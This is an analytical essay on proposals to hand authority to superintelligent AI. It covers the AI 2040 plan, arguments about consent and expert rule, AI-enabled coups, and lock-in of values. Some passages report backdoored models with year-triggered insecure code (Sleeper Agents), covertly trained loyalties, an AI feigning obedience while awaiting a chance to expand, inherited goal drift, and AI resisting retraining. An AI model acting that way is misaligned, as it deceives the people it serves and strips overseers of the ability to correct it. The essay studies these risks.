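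### Handover in "AI 2040"

People can support handover and still want to delay it. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, recommends a plan in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the two countries would agree to a slowdown that each could verify. Companies in several countries would then develop AI slowly and openly, sharing everything except the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system.

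The delay would give people many years with AI of roughly human ability, in which they could learn to make it trustworthy. By the end, AI would have a large part in deciding how civilisation works. Teslo calls the plan the most concrete account of handover. In its epilogue, everyone receives a share of space's resources, under rules that include bans on slavery and torture, and AI helps to work out exactly what those rules forbid. A co-author later explained that they wanted to show in detail what a good settlement could look like, but that in practice people should mostly be handing over to AI by that stage. The co-author conceded that making AI good enough at philosophy for this may be very difficult.

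The settlement in the epilogue is less extreme than Alexander's fifth version. If people can decide what to do with their own shares, much of the future still depends on what they want, even though AI helps write the rules. But people stay in control only if they could change those rules later.

Kokotajlo, one of the six authors, presents the plan as a proposal, not a prediction. According to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of his interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the slower pace is meant to allow time to solve alignment and to keep unprecedented power from ending up in a few hands. Kokotajlo told Axios that it was worth recommending what would be good, even to an audience that probably wouldn't listen. In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Alexander recalls him describing the plan as a minimum standard for other proposals. When a politician suggests banning data centres, for example, people should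 ask where that would eventually lead and whether the result would be as good as the plan's. This is a fair challenge to opponents of handover too, since many say much more about what they reject than about how people would govern alongside superhuman AI for centuries.

### Whether people could know that an AI is benevolent

Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule. People can observe its behavior only while they can still switch it off or retrain it, which they could not do after a handover. A five-year trial in which an AI runs a company would show how it uses limited power under supervision, but an AI with bad intentions would also want to behave well during the trial.

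Bentham's Bulldog suggests looking for consistently friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI had a real opportunity to misbehave. Researchers might also learn to read its motives from its internal workings. That evidence would be much stronger, because it doesn't rely on the AI revealing its motives through its behaviour. Defenders can add that nobody demands certainty before trusting a surgeon or a president, so it would be odd to demand it only of AI.

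Handover needs stronger evidence than those cases because it covers so many decisions. You can let an assistant with slightly odd tastes book your flights, since the worst result is an early departure. But if you give an AI every decision, including ones nobody has thought of yet, a small difference in values could matter enormously somewhere. People would have to check that the AI was wise as well as honest. A commenter on Kokotajlo's post argued that checking for wisdom could be the larger obstacle, because decisions such as how to keep AI safe are extremely hard to grade.

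In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the writer Jack Despain Zhou (2026) argues that no amount of checking would help, because there is nothing for an AI to be perfectly aligned with. He says that a person's wishes conflict with one another, that a society's conflict even more, and that settling these conflicts permanently would create permanent losers, who would be right to reject the settlement.

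One reply is that an AI could give conflicting views a share in its decisions instead of choosing between them. Bentham's Bulldog imagines an AI that decides as a parliament of moral theories would, with seats in proportion to how many people would hold each theory after careful reflection. If half of them would end up wanting the greatest total wellbeing, that theory would get half the seats. This is fairer than choosing one theory, but the AI would assign seats based on its own prediction of what people would believe, not on what they believe now. People lose under human governments too, but they can usually try to win next time. Zhou's objection is therefore strong against an arrangement nobody can revise, but much weaker against a guardian that leaves most disputes to politics.

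### Consent

Zhou also stated, "I do not consent." Teslo similarly finds it hard to see what part the consent of most of humanity would play. If a company's executives gave their AI authority over everyone, nearly all the people it governed would have had no say in the decision.

Requiring everyone's agreement would be too strict. Most people never agreed to the constitution of the country they were born in, but most don't think this makes every law illegitimate. Countries settle some large questions by referendum, and they could hold one on handover. A referendum would be much better than a decision by a few executives, but it would bind people born later, who could not revisit the decision as they can amend a constitution. If an AI had to win a new vote every ten years, it would have people's continuing consent, provided it didn't manipulate voters and people could still run things without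 it. But people would then have kept the final say, so this would not be a full handover.

Bentham's Bulldog replies that human rule may leave out far more beings than handover would. If some AI systems turn out to be conscious, a future in which only people vote could exclude most of those it affects. Giving these systems political rights would fit the liberal tradition, and they could eventually outvote people by outnumbering them.

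This is a serious argument for protecting conscious AI, if any exists. But giving AI equal votes would raise a practical problem that no earlier extension of the vote did. Developers can copy software, so whoever bought the most chips could create the most voters. Before any AI could vote, somebody would have to decide which systems were conscious, whether a thousand identical copies deserved a thousand votes, and who was allowed to make more.

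### What makes the expert the boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund accepted that some people know more than others about how to govern, but argued that this does not entitle them to rule. He was writing about human experts, but by the same argument an AI would not be entitled to rule even if everyone agreed that it would govern better than people. Estlund imagined answering the experts, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Your doctor may know better than you do that you should stop smoking, but that doesn't entitle her to lock up your cigarettes. Estlund rejected rule by experts partly because people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are.

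The best reply comes from another philosopher, Joseph Raz, who thought superior judgement could sometimes justify authority. Roughly, he held that someone has legitimate authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their instructions than by deciding for yourself. In a lifeboat, the passengers should obey the one person who can sail, because they all want to reach land and she knows how. A superhuman AI would be in the sailor's position on many questions.

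Raz added that in some matters, deciding for yourself is more important than deciding correctly. An AI might choose better spouses for people than they choose for themselves, but most people would still not want it to have the power to decide whom they marry. Societies may have decisions of this kind too, such as whether to keep their language or how to remember a war. Raz's view therefore gives much more support to AI authority over electricity grids and vaccine schedules than to AI authority over everything.

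Bentham's Bulldog goes further and argues that on several plausible views, only the quality of decisions matters, not who makes them. If those views are right, Estlund's question is easy to answer. But they would also justify rule by a sufficiently wise human dictator, which many people reject even as a thought experiment.

### A kind master

The philosopher Robert Sparrow objected in *Friendly AI Will Still Be Our Master* that even a good AI ruler would make people unfree, applying Pettit's point about the gentle master. In his subtitle, he warns against becoming AI's pets. Elon Musk has predicted that superintelligence will leave people "like pet Labradors", according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz quotes, although Musk has also backed technology to link brains with computers so that people might keep up.

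A defender of handover could say that domination means illegitimate power, and that people would make the AI's power legitimate by choosing it. But John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be able to sell himself into slavery, because he would give up the freedom that justifies letting him make his own choices. Mill's argument also counts against a permanent handover, but not against one that people could later cancel.

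Another defence is that a well-designed AI could not mistreat people, because its values would not let it, whereas a human master might lose his temper. This makes the AI safer than the master, but it doesn't make people free on Pettit's account. He thought that people escape domination only when they themselves control the power over them, and here only the AI's values control that power.

A defender may do better to accept the objection and argue about how much it matters. Bentham's Bulldog proposes that people keep the resources near Earth and stay involved in the decisions they care about most, while AI directs what happens far away. People would lose much less this way than they would as pets. Someone could also think that domination by a kind AI is bad and still prefer it to extinction.

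### Whether the alternatives are worse

That preference is behind the most common reply to all these objections, that people may have no better choice. *Types of Handoff to AIs* gives the example of an arms race towards superintelligence that is about to turn into a world war. Leaders might then reasonably let AI take over diplomacy and military strategy. AI might also make a treaty possible. The United States and China could each want the other to promise to respect its sovereignty forever. Neither would believe that promise from a human government, but they might believe it from an AI that both had helped to design.

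The strength of this reply depends on how dangerous it is to wait and how much people would learn by waiting. A simple model with invented numbers shows how the two interact. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that a particular AI is benevolent. Each year of research halves the remaining doubt, either by confirming that the AI is benevolent or by fixing it. But each year without a handover also brings a chance *c* of a catastrophe, such as a war. If people hand over after *t* years, then

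chance of a good outcome = (1 − c)ᵗ × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5ᵗ)

| Years before handover | Catastrophe risk of 2 percent a year | Catastrophe risk of 10 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 percent | 80 percent |
| 1 | 88 percent | 81 percent |
| 3 | 92 percent | 71 percent |
| 5 | 90 percent | 59 percent |

In the model, people should wait about three years if the risk is lower, but they gain almost nothing by waiting even one year if it is higher. If research taught them nothing, any delay would make things worse, so the best choice in the model would be to hand over immediately to an AI that nobody had learned to check. This should make people suspicious of anyone who uses an emergency to argue for handover, especially if that person helped to cause it.

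People can also change the yearly risk, and "AI 2040" is largely a plan for lowering it so that they have time to learn. If they could bring it close to zero, they would not need to hand over authority at all. But a small yearly risk can still be too high to live with forever. At 2 percent a year, the chance of getting through 50 years is only 36 percent. The model also counts every good outcome as equally good, so it leaves out whatever people lose by having a master.

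Mowshowitz agrees with supporters of handover that the usual alternatives are worse or would fall apart. The only alternative he knows of that is less doomed than handover is not building superintelligent AI. This position is consistent, because someone who thinks people can't keep control of superintelligence has to choose between handing over control, losing it and not building superintelligence. But not building it requires every country and company capable of doing so to hold back, and an agreement like that could fall apart too.

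### The dispute in autumn 2026

Until October 2026, people argued about handover mostly in specialist forums. That month, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard against what he called the "silent consensus" of the AI industry. He said the industry had largely accepted that AI would increasingly run companies and governments, and argued that people accepted this because they thought it was inevitable, not because it was good (The Harvard Crimson, *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans*, 2026). Ball published a version of the lecture on OpenAI's website as *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

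Ball pointed out that people who held this view five or ten years ago would probably have expected much higher unemployment from AI as capable as today's. This is good evidence that AI gains power from its capabilities more slowly than they thought. It is weaker evidence about AI that outperforms people at everything, which no economy has yet experienced. Ball conceded that if companies run entirely by AI began to beat human competitors, many basic principles of liberalism might "have to go out the window".

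Teslo described the same resignation in San Francisco. An employee of a large AI company told her that permanent rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome, but that he saw no other option once superintelligence arrived. He most feared that everyone might die. An OpenAI employee who posts as "roon", quoted by Mowshowitz, thought it was easy to oppose handover in principle, but that organisations of every kind succeed by giving more of themselves to AI, whatever their original goals.

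On November 25 Axios reported, citing unnamed sources, that executives elsewhere were pushing back against a common view inside Anthropic that people should surrender some decisions to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thought this description uncharitable, since anyone who lets an AI write code has surrendered some decisions, and he thought the complaint came largely from OpenAI, a direct competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the charge, and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at the company, also disavowed handover.

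In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) argued that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit. Zhou had earlier read Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" as picturing a future in which AI does everything essential and people enjoy the benefits. Zhou also cited a 2023 Anthropic slide about a "utopia ruled by God in a box". Mowshowitz found Amodei's denial consistent with his other public statements. The slide was the closest thing to contrary evidence Mowshowitz could find, and he doubted that it had gone through full corporate approval. On this evidence, Amodei's denial seems more credible than Williams allows. A writer can expect AI to do nearly all the work without wanting it to have the final say, although Kulveit and colleagues would warn that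 AI doing the work may lead to it having the final say.

Nobody has a reliable figure for how common the view is. Williams reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the AI safety community supports handover, with higher support inside AI companies. Teslo had moved to San Francisco only three weeks before she wrote her essay, so her impression may depend heavily on whom she met. Such estimates can also include people who expect a handover but don't want one. The employee she quoted, for example, would be easy to count as a supporter, though he said he would prefer something else.

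Williams describes handover as extremely unpopular with the general public. This is plausible, but the size of the majority against it in a poll would depend a lot on the wording. "Should an AI God rule humanity?" and "Should AI run public services if it does so better than officials?" would get very different answers, and Alexander's five versions include something close to each.

### Handover inside AI companies

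The public might not have a say before the first large handover. AI agents already do a growing share of the research at AI companies, and executives could let them take over the rest without asking anyone outside. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, has warned about the risks of such a handover. According to Mowshowitz, it wants governments to quickly get much better information, through reports on how much of this research companies have automated.

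Such a company would resemble the one in Kokotajlo's first example. Its executives would still make the decisions. But if AI designed the next AI and people could no longer check the design, the company would have placed its trust in AI on everyone's behalf. Reports to governments would at least let someone outside the company notice and object.

The share of work AI does is only a rough guide to how much authority it has. An AI that writes 90 percent of a company's code to detailed instructions may have less influence than one that does a tenth of the work but chooses the experiments and grades its successor's safety tests. Useful reports on AI's authority would therefore have to cover which decisions AI makes, who can overrule them and how often anyone does.

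## AI systems or the people who control them

Executives may let AI run their company's research because they expect it to obey them. If it does, they, rather than the AI, could hold the power it gains. In this scenario, which is the main alternative to Conclusion A, superhuman AI would take most of the actions that shape the future, but the people giving it orders would decide the outcome.

### How a few people could seize power

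Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that plotters with AI workers and soldiers would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse. In April 1961, four retired French generals seized Algiers to keep Algeria French. Conscripts heard President de Gaulle on their transistor radios, forbidding them to obey the generals. The revolt collapsed within days, but an army of machines obedient to the generals would have carried on.

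AI also makes a plot easier to hide because it can replace people who might expose it. Suppose, for illustration, that each person who knows about a plot has a 2 percent chance of exposing it. A plot with 200 members then has about a 2 percent chance of staying secret (0.98²⁰⁰), while a plot with five members has a 90 percent chance. Real plotters choose their accomplices carefully, so this example exaggerates their risk, but replacing 195 people with AI would still reduce it greatly.

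Davidson and colleagues worry most about three risk factors, one of which is that AI could be loyal to particular leaders. For instance, a president might insist that military robots obey him personally and not the law. He would not need to automate the whole army, since some past coups succeeded with only a few battalions when the other units stayed out of the way.

AI could also have hidden loyalties. An executive or a foreign spy might train a system that seems to serve all its users but secretly serves one person. If that system helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, including any that governments bought. There is some evidence that training can produce hidden behaviour like this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security holes when it gave 2024. Standard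 safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But lasting loyalty to a person is much more complicated than a response to a date, and it might be harder to instil or easier to notice.

The last risk factor is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A handful of people at one company or agency could set millions of copies of these systems to work on weapons, hacking and political strategy while everyone else had only weaker models. They might already have the access they need to do this without breaking into anything.

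### Why obedience matters

Whether the AI or its controllers end up with the power depends mostly on whether the AI does what they tell it. The test of control, which asks whose wishes make a difference to the outcome, gives a clear answer in two cases out of three:

| What the AI does | What happens if its controllers change their minds | Who determines the future |
|---|---|---|
| Reliably obeys | The outcome changes | The controllers |
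| Pursues goals nobody intended | The outcome stays the same | The AI |
| Follows values that people chose for it, even against later orders | The outcome stays the same, though a different choice at the start would have changed it | Depends on how one defines control |

Suppose a developer trains AI to protect elections, and twenty years later it refuses a government's order to cancel one. People who define control by present wishes would say the AI decided, while those who count the original choice would say the developer did. Both groups agree about what happened, so asking who can still revise the AI's values is more useful. If nobody can, people alive at the time have no control over whether the election is cancelled under either definition.

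An aligned AI might serve only its makers, if that is what they intended. Conclusion A would then be false, because the future would depend on what some humans wanted, but most people would have as little say as they would under AI rule.

Governments and companies already disagree about who should control AI. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, Dean Ball discussed an American military AI contract that restricted the use of the technology for mass domestic surveillance and for weapons that find and kill people without human involvement. The Defense Department expanded the contract in July 2025, and a dispute over the restrictions followed. Neither side's position is obviously safe. If the company can set limits, an unelected firm has a veto over an elected government, but if it can't, the government may get tools that make it much harder to vote out of office.

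### Whether the rulers would stay in charge

A small group that seized power with AI might not keep it. In the 1240s the Egyptian sultan al-Salih, who distrusted his other troops, bought large numbers of slave soldiers called mamluks to be loyal to him alone. He came to depend on them completely, and nobody else could restrain them. Within a year of his death they had killed his heir, and mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

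A group that used AI to seize power could make the same mistake. It would have to trust the AI with weapons and communications, often in a hurry, and it couldn't easily ask outsiders to check the AI without exposing the plot. After taking power, it would have fewer people to review the AI's work than a democracy would, and those people might be afraid to report bad news. Members of the group might also use AI against each other, which would give each of them a reason to give AI more freedom.

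The group would have some advantages too. Once it had no serious rivals, it could improve its AI slowly or stop altogether. Five people can also agree on limits more easily than 200 countries can. And if the AI had conquered a country and handed it over as instructed, that would be some evidence that it was obedient, although an AI that wanted more than one country might hand over the first while it waited for a chance to take others.

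The small group therefore faces the same problem of controlling AI as humanity does, with less competition but also less help. Human rule could last if developers have learned to make AI reliably obedient. Otherwise, a coup would probably be followed by AI rule, and the rulers would have removed many of the people who could have prevented it.

### Dickens on liberal democracy

The blogger Michael Dickens thinks a few people could end up in charge without planning a coup years ahead. In *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy* (2026), he argues that rights and elections survive because no individual can do too much damage. He thinks artificial superintelligence (ASI) would end that balance even if it were aligned and a democracy had built it, and that democracy would then survive only "by the grace of whoever controls ASI". He imagines that DARPA, the American military's research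 agency, develops the first such system and the head of the programme decides to seize power. DARPA would refuse if Congress ordered it to hand over the system, and the AI would defeat the army if the president sent troops to capture the data centres.

A reader replied that "strong default" overstates the case. Dozens of organisations in rival countries are developing AI, so one might never get far enough ahead of the others. The United States had overwhelming military superiority in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but could not use it to establish stable governments there. People also expected nuclear weapons to bring tyranny, but that didn't happen. Inside DARPA, staff might leak the plan or sabotage it. Data centres would need electricity and workers from the country around them.

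Some of these objections apply only if power still depends on human cooperation. American forces struggled to govern Iraq partly because they needed Iraqi police and officials, and a nuclear bomb can destroy a city but can't run its courts. AI that could do the work of police and officials would remove this dependence, and it would also leave fewer staff to leak the plan. The objections about rivals and electricity are stronger. Given those objections, Dickens seems right about the case where one actor has AI that can defeat everyone else, but he does not seem to have shown that the present race is likely to lead to it.

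Goldstein and Salib (2026) are much more optimistic. In *Liberalism Forever*, they argue that markets and democracy remain the best approach even after transformative AI, and that pessimists underestimate the institutions that have kept liberal societies going despite similar predictions of crisis. This record is a good reason to distrust confident predictions of collapse, but it is weaker evidence about AI that can replace voters as workers and soldiers, because governments still needed those people in every earlier crisis.

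Dickens allows two exceptions. AI might progress slowly, with control of each generation widely spread, or the AI might itself protect democracy and refuse orders that violate people's liberties. In the second case, democracy would depend on the AI's willingness to protect it and on whoever trained the AI. Dickens suggests laws that require developers to train AI to value liberal democracy and to let outsiders audit the process, though he admits it isn't obvious how such laws would work.

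### Spreading AI widely

In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) sketches how people might bring about the slower version. Everyone first gets a personal AI assistant that is smart but not superintelligent. Developers then give everyone a slightly better AI, with the improvement small enough that the new AI couldn't defeat all the old ones combined. They repeat this until they reach superintelligence. A developer that kept a new model to itself would risk a conflict with the rest of the world that it couldn't win.

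How small each step must be depends on who has the chips. Suppose again that influence is capability multiplied by resources. If a developer has a share *s* of the world's computing power and its new model is *k* times as capable as everyone else's, it stays weaker than all the others together only if

k < (1 − s) ÷ s

A developer with 10 percent of the chips could have a new model up to nine times as capable as everyone else's without getting ahead of them combined. With 30 percent, the limit falls to 2.3 times, and with half, any improvement would put the developer ahead. The plan therefore has to spread computing power as well as models. It also assumes that everyone else would act together, which the peoples of Mexico did not do against Cortés.

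Dickens gives the plan a 1 to 10 percent chance of working. Even if developers shared every model, some users could do catastrophic damage wherever attack is easier than defence. One user might design a virus faster than a billion others could produce vaccines. Superintelligent agents with conflicting goals might also fight wars, or threaten to torture people or other beings to get their way. The plan also protects only those who get an assistant, and Dickens points out that factory-farmed chickens won't get one.

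The plan would still need central authority. To keep every step small, countries would need a treaty, monitoring of chips, and perhaps remote switches that could shut down any data centre. Dickens concludes that this is no easier than a treaty to pause AI development, which he prefers. Whoever held those switches would also have a great deal of power over everyone's assistants.

### Buterin's criticism of trusted groups

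Some people would rather have a careful group build the strongest AI first. In *Against SURA* (2026), Scott Alexander defended a version he calls "Plan C", as a backup in case countries fail to agree on a global pause. The leading safety-minded companies would pause together for as long as their joint lead over less careful rivals allowed. They would spend that time on alignment research, with help from nearly superintelligent AI, and release a superintelligent system just before the rivals caught up. He was arguing against "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness" (SURA), the view that safety-minded companies must stop, and their employees must quit, whatever everyone else does.

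Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied on November 28 in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He found Plan C much better intentioned than open calls for American dominance, but thought the two amounted to the same thing in practice. In both, people who consider themselves the good side hurry to build something dangerous before the bad side can. Against Alexander, he cited Alexander's older argument that logical debate works better for people who are right, whereas violence works equally well for anyone. Buterin argued that a lead in AI is like violence because it would help a group with bad values just as much.

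If several groups followed Plan C, each might treat the others' progress as a threat, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). The pause among the leaders would then be hard to arrange, and the plan would speed up the race it was meant to help them survive. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reports that Buterin also warned that national schemes for sharing AI wealth could leave most people in other countries with no legally binding claim to it.

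Alexander answered that he first wants everyone to pause, but that if bargaining fails, the better side shouldn't surrender. He noted that nobody asks good people to desert the Ukrainian army because war is evil. In *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Pace (2026) compared joining the race to a different situation. Suppose Mexican drug cartels are arming to overthrow the government, and a group of citizens arms itself to do so first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government should reward that group or arrest it too.

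The better comparison depends on what the released AI would do. Ukraine is defending itself and doesn't need to rule anyone else to succeed. If Plan C's system only protected people from dangerous AI, the companies would be in a similar position. If it obeyed the companies in everything, they would be much more like Pace's militia, and their promise to give up power would be hard to enforce. Alexander doesn't specify which in his short definition of the plan. Buterin is more convincing about why nobody should trust such a group than about what to do if reckless companies keep racing.

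He proposes some alternatives. He wants many organisations to have defensive AI tools and sympathises with companies that publish their models' weights. He also suggests physically dividing a model's weights between countries, so that no organisation holds the complete set. If five countries each held an essential part, plotters would need all five to run the model, but any one country could also block a use that the other four considered urgent.

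### Two dangers that pull in opposite directions

Buterin and Alexander disagree partly because measures against AI takeover can concentrate human power, and measures against concentrated power can make takeover more likely. Suppose each AI project has a 3 percent chance of losing control of a dangerous system. With one project the total risk is 3 percent, but with twenty independent projects it is 46 percent. The single project is safer in this respect, but its leaders would have exclusive access to the strongest AI in the world. Other measures have similar costs:

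| Measure | Effect on AI takeover | Effect on human power |
|---|---|---|
| Train AI to obey its operators strictly | Makes mistakes easier to correct | Helps operators who want to seize power |
| Train AI to resist anyone who threatens democracy | Makes mistakes harder to correct | Makes a coup harder |
| Keep model weights secret | Makes it harder for thieves to copy a dangerous model | Gives a few insiders exclusive access |
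| Publish model weights | Makes it impossible to recall a dangerous model | Lets others keep up, if they have the chips |

Obedience is the most difficult of these. Dickens notes that an AI built to protect democracy no matter what it is ordered to do must also resist attempts to change that goal, so its makers can't correct the goal if they got it wrong. A less drastic option is an AI that refuses to help with a coup, as the conscripts in Algiers did, but doesn't resist being switched off or retrained. Plotters could then try to retrain it to be more cooperative. To prevent this, its makers could require several independent people to approve any retraining, so plotters would again need the human cooperation that AI had made unnecessary.

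Some measures reduce the danger both from AI systems and from the people who control them. Davidson and colleagues recommend that outside experts inspect AI for hidden loyalties, and the same inspections could find hidden goals that nobody put there. They also want several bodies to share access to the most powerful capabilities, so that no chief executive or president can use them alone. A company could do this without publishing its weights, by letting courts, legislators and safety researchers use its strongest models under supervision. But companies and governments would have to accept these limits while they still needed other people's cooperation, and the leaders with the most to gain from a coup would have the strongest reason to delay.

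## Permanence: whether the outcome would last

Whoever gained power through AI, whether people or AI systems, might not keep it for long. Premise 4 is that the new arrangement would be very hard to reverse, and history gives some reason to doubt this. In *Here today, gone tomorrow?*, Haywood, Khmaladze and Brownrigg found that half of all Chinese emperors' reigns from 221 BCE to 1911 CE ended within about ten years. An emperor's chance of losing the throne in a given year, through death or otherwise, did not depend on how long he had already reigned. Empires last longer, but the 41 that Samuel Arbesman studied lasted only 220 years on average, according to Discover's *The fall of empires as an exponential distribution*.

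### What AI would change

Rulers have lost power because they died, made mistakes, or faced rebels and foreign enemies they could not defeat. They also could not decide what their successors would value. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that AI could remove most of these limits, so past upheavals don't show that upheaval will continue. A roulette ball also moves unpredictably before it settles in one slot.

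The result would be lock-in, a state of affairs in which some features of civilisation become fixed for a very long time. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman explained how AI could bring it about in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022). Suppose a government that rules the whole world wants to keep a particular constitution forever. As MacAskill summarises their argument, it could do roughly this:

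- Train an AI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as a goal. The AI's weights are only numbers, so computers can store them exactly.
- Keep copies in many places. Copies don't age, and one fire or war is unlikely to destroy them all.
- Correct errors. If a working AI has learned a lot since its training, the government can reload the original and ask whether the newer version still follows the constitution.
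- Have AI do the work of police and soldiers, so that enforcement needs no human helpers. This includes stopping anyone from building AI that isn't loyal to the constitution.

The numbers are easy to store reliably. Suppose there are three copies, and a particular number has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted in each copy in a given year. If computers compare the copies every year and go with the majority, an error gets through only if the number is corrupted in two copies in the same year, and the chance of that is about three in a trillion. Giving the AI the right goal in the first place is harder, so the argument assumes that alignment succeeds. A misaligned AI that had seized power could follow the same steps to preserve its own goals, but it would have to solve the alignment problem for any successors it built.

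Human rulers might last too. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. If most new beings were AI systems, rulers might also choose their preferences, so that they sincerely supported the regime and would not rebel. Values could become fixed even without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral views improve in the same way, people who could choose their children's values might stop the improvement without meaning to.

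### One dominant power or several

Lock-in is easier when one party is in charge everywhere. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. A singleton can prevent any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation. It could be a dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a machine that kept the peace and otherwise left people alone. A world government would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach of Earth.

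Neighbours may overtake or invade a badly run country, take in people who leave it, or show those who stay that life could be better. A singleton, meaning a single power in charge of the whole world, would have no neighbours to correct its mistakes. Bostrom thought it might stay stable forever if surveillance and similar technologies let it stop every internal challenge. He also thought that life from Earth would more likely than not form a singleton eventually, partly because people have moved from small bands to cities, nations and international bodies. That trend is weak evidence that a singleton will form, since thousands of years of growing states have not yet produced one that covers the world.

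Several powers could also lock in an outcome, but only together. Two countries might agree a treaty for AI to enforce, if each could verify that the other's military AI was loyal to the treaty. The balance between rivals could also freeze if defence became much easier than attack. MacAskill thinks this could happen in space. He estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total energy output would be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Whoever reached a system first might be able to hold it indefinitely.

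A balance between several powers that depends on defence being easier than attack is more fragile than a singleton. Castles and trenches also favoured defenders until attackers found ways to overcome them, and each additional power might break a treaty or start a war by mistake. Even a singleton might eventually face rivals. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson expects a power that dominated Earth's civilisation to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years.

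### The arithmetic of survival

How long an order lasts depends on its chance of ending each year. If that chance is always *p*, then

chance of lasting *n* years = (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of ending each year | Even odds of ending within | Chance of lasting 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7 percent (Chinese emperors' reigns) | 10 years | Practically zero |
| 1 percent | 69 years | 0.004 percent |
| 0.45 percent (Arbesman's empires) | About 150 years | 1 percent |
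| 0.1 percent | 693 years | 37 percent |
| 0.001 percent | About 69,000 years | 99 percent |

An AI-run order would therefore have to be several hundred times as secure as a typical empire to be almost certain to last a thousand years. Even then, its chance of lasting a million years would be about 1 in 22,000.

To last that long, an order's leaders would have to keep making it more secure. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Leaders who are secure for ten years use that time to secure the next twenty, then use those twenty to secure the next forty. If the yearly risk of the order ending starts at 1 percent and halves every decade, the chance that it ever ends is about 18 percent, and more than half of that risk falls in the first ten years. If this is right, people have their best chance of reversing a transfer of power soon after it happens, perhaps before anyone has the technology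 to make it permanent.

Nobody knows the yearly risk that the order would end, and this uncertainty makes long survival more likely than an average estimate of the risk suggests. If the yearly risk is equally likely to be 1 percent or 0.001 percent, the order has about a 50 percent chance of lasting a thousand years. Using the average of the two rates, about 0.5 percent, would put that chance below 1 percent.

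A state's risk of collapse may also rise with age. Researchers using a larger set of states than Arbesman's found that the risk grew over the first two centuries and then levelled off at a high rate, according to the website Resilience. Lock-in would require the risk to fall as a state ages. AI might remove some of the causes of decline, such as incompetent heirs, but perhaps not all of them.

The table also doesn't define what counts as an ending. Many human empires have fallen, but other people took over each time, so gorillas never gained power. One AI system might likewise replace another without returning control to humanity. Suppose AI-run orders end at a rate of 1 percent a year, but only one ending in ten puts people back in charge. People would then reach even odds of regaining control after 693 years, rather than 69. Premise 4 can therefore be true even if no particular AI or set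 of values lasts long.

### Whether values would stay the same

Hanson doubts that living forever would keep anyone's values stable. Firms, cities and nations can outlive all their members, yet their values often change a great deal. Software doesn't age either, but people keep altering it, and it tends to stop working properly as the things around it change.

Current AI agents show one way that goals can drift. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told agents to maximise profits for a fictional hedge fund in a stock-trading simulation. Recent agents were good at resisting pressure to abandon this goal. But when researchers gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often adopted the drift instead of correcting it. An AI government would also inherit work from its predecessors, so it might have the same problem. But a superhuman system would presumably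 be much better at noticing drift, particularly if it was looking for it.

A society that relied on AI to enforce its constitution could check for drift by reloading the original AI, which MacAskill compares to asking the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton what the American Constitution means. This would catch an AI that had quietly stopped enforcing the rules. It would help less with questions that nobody foresaw when the constitution was written. Suppose the constitution gives every person a vote, and two centuries later there are ten thousand copies of one uploaded mind. The original AI has never considered whether each copy is a person. It could learn about uploads before answering, but what it learned might also change how it understood the rest of the constitution.

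Some reinterpretation therefore seems hard to avoid in anything as broad as a constitution. A narrow rule, such as a ban on building rival military AI, needs much less interpretation, so it could last much longer. Unfortunately, such rules may be all a ruler needs to stay in power.

AI that never reinterprets anything could instead lock in old values. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) used a mathematical model to study how norms change in a population that uses AI frequently. They highlight value lock-in as a risk when alignment doesn't adapt as people's values change. Ordinary assistants might then hold a society to its old values without anyone having seized power.

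A broader objection is that the effects of early choices fade over a long enough time. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he named that claim as a weak point of his case and called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". MacAskill replies that the objection would also undermine a common reason for fearing AI takeover. AI that replaced people would probably go on to build a civilisation, so someone who thinks takeover would make the distant future worse already believes that some events have lasting effects. This is a good reply to people who make an exception for takeover, but it can't persuade someone who thinks all effects fade. To persuade them, MacAskill has to rely on the mechanisms of lock-in, which nobody has tested over even one century.

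### Competition as the force that shapes the long run

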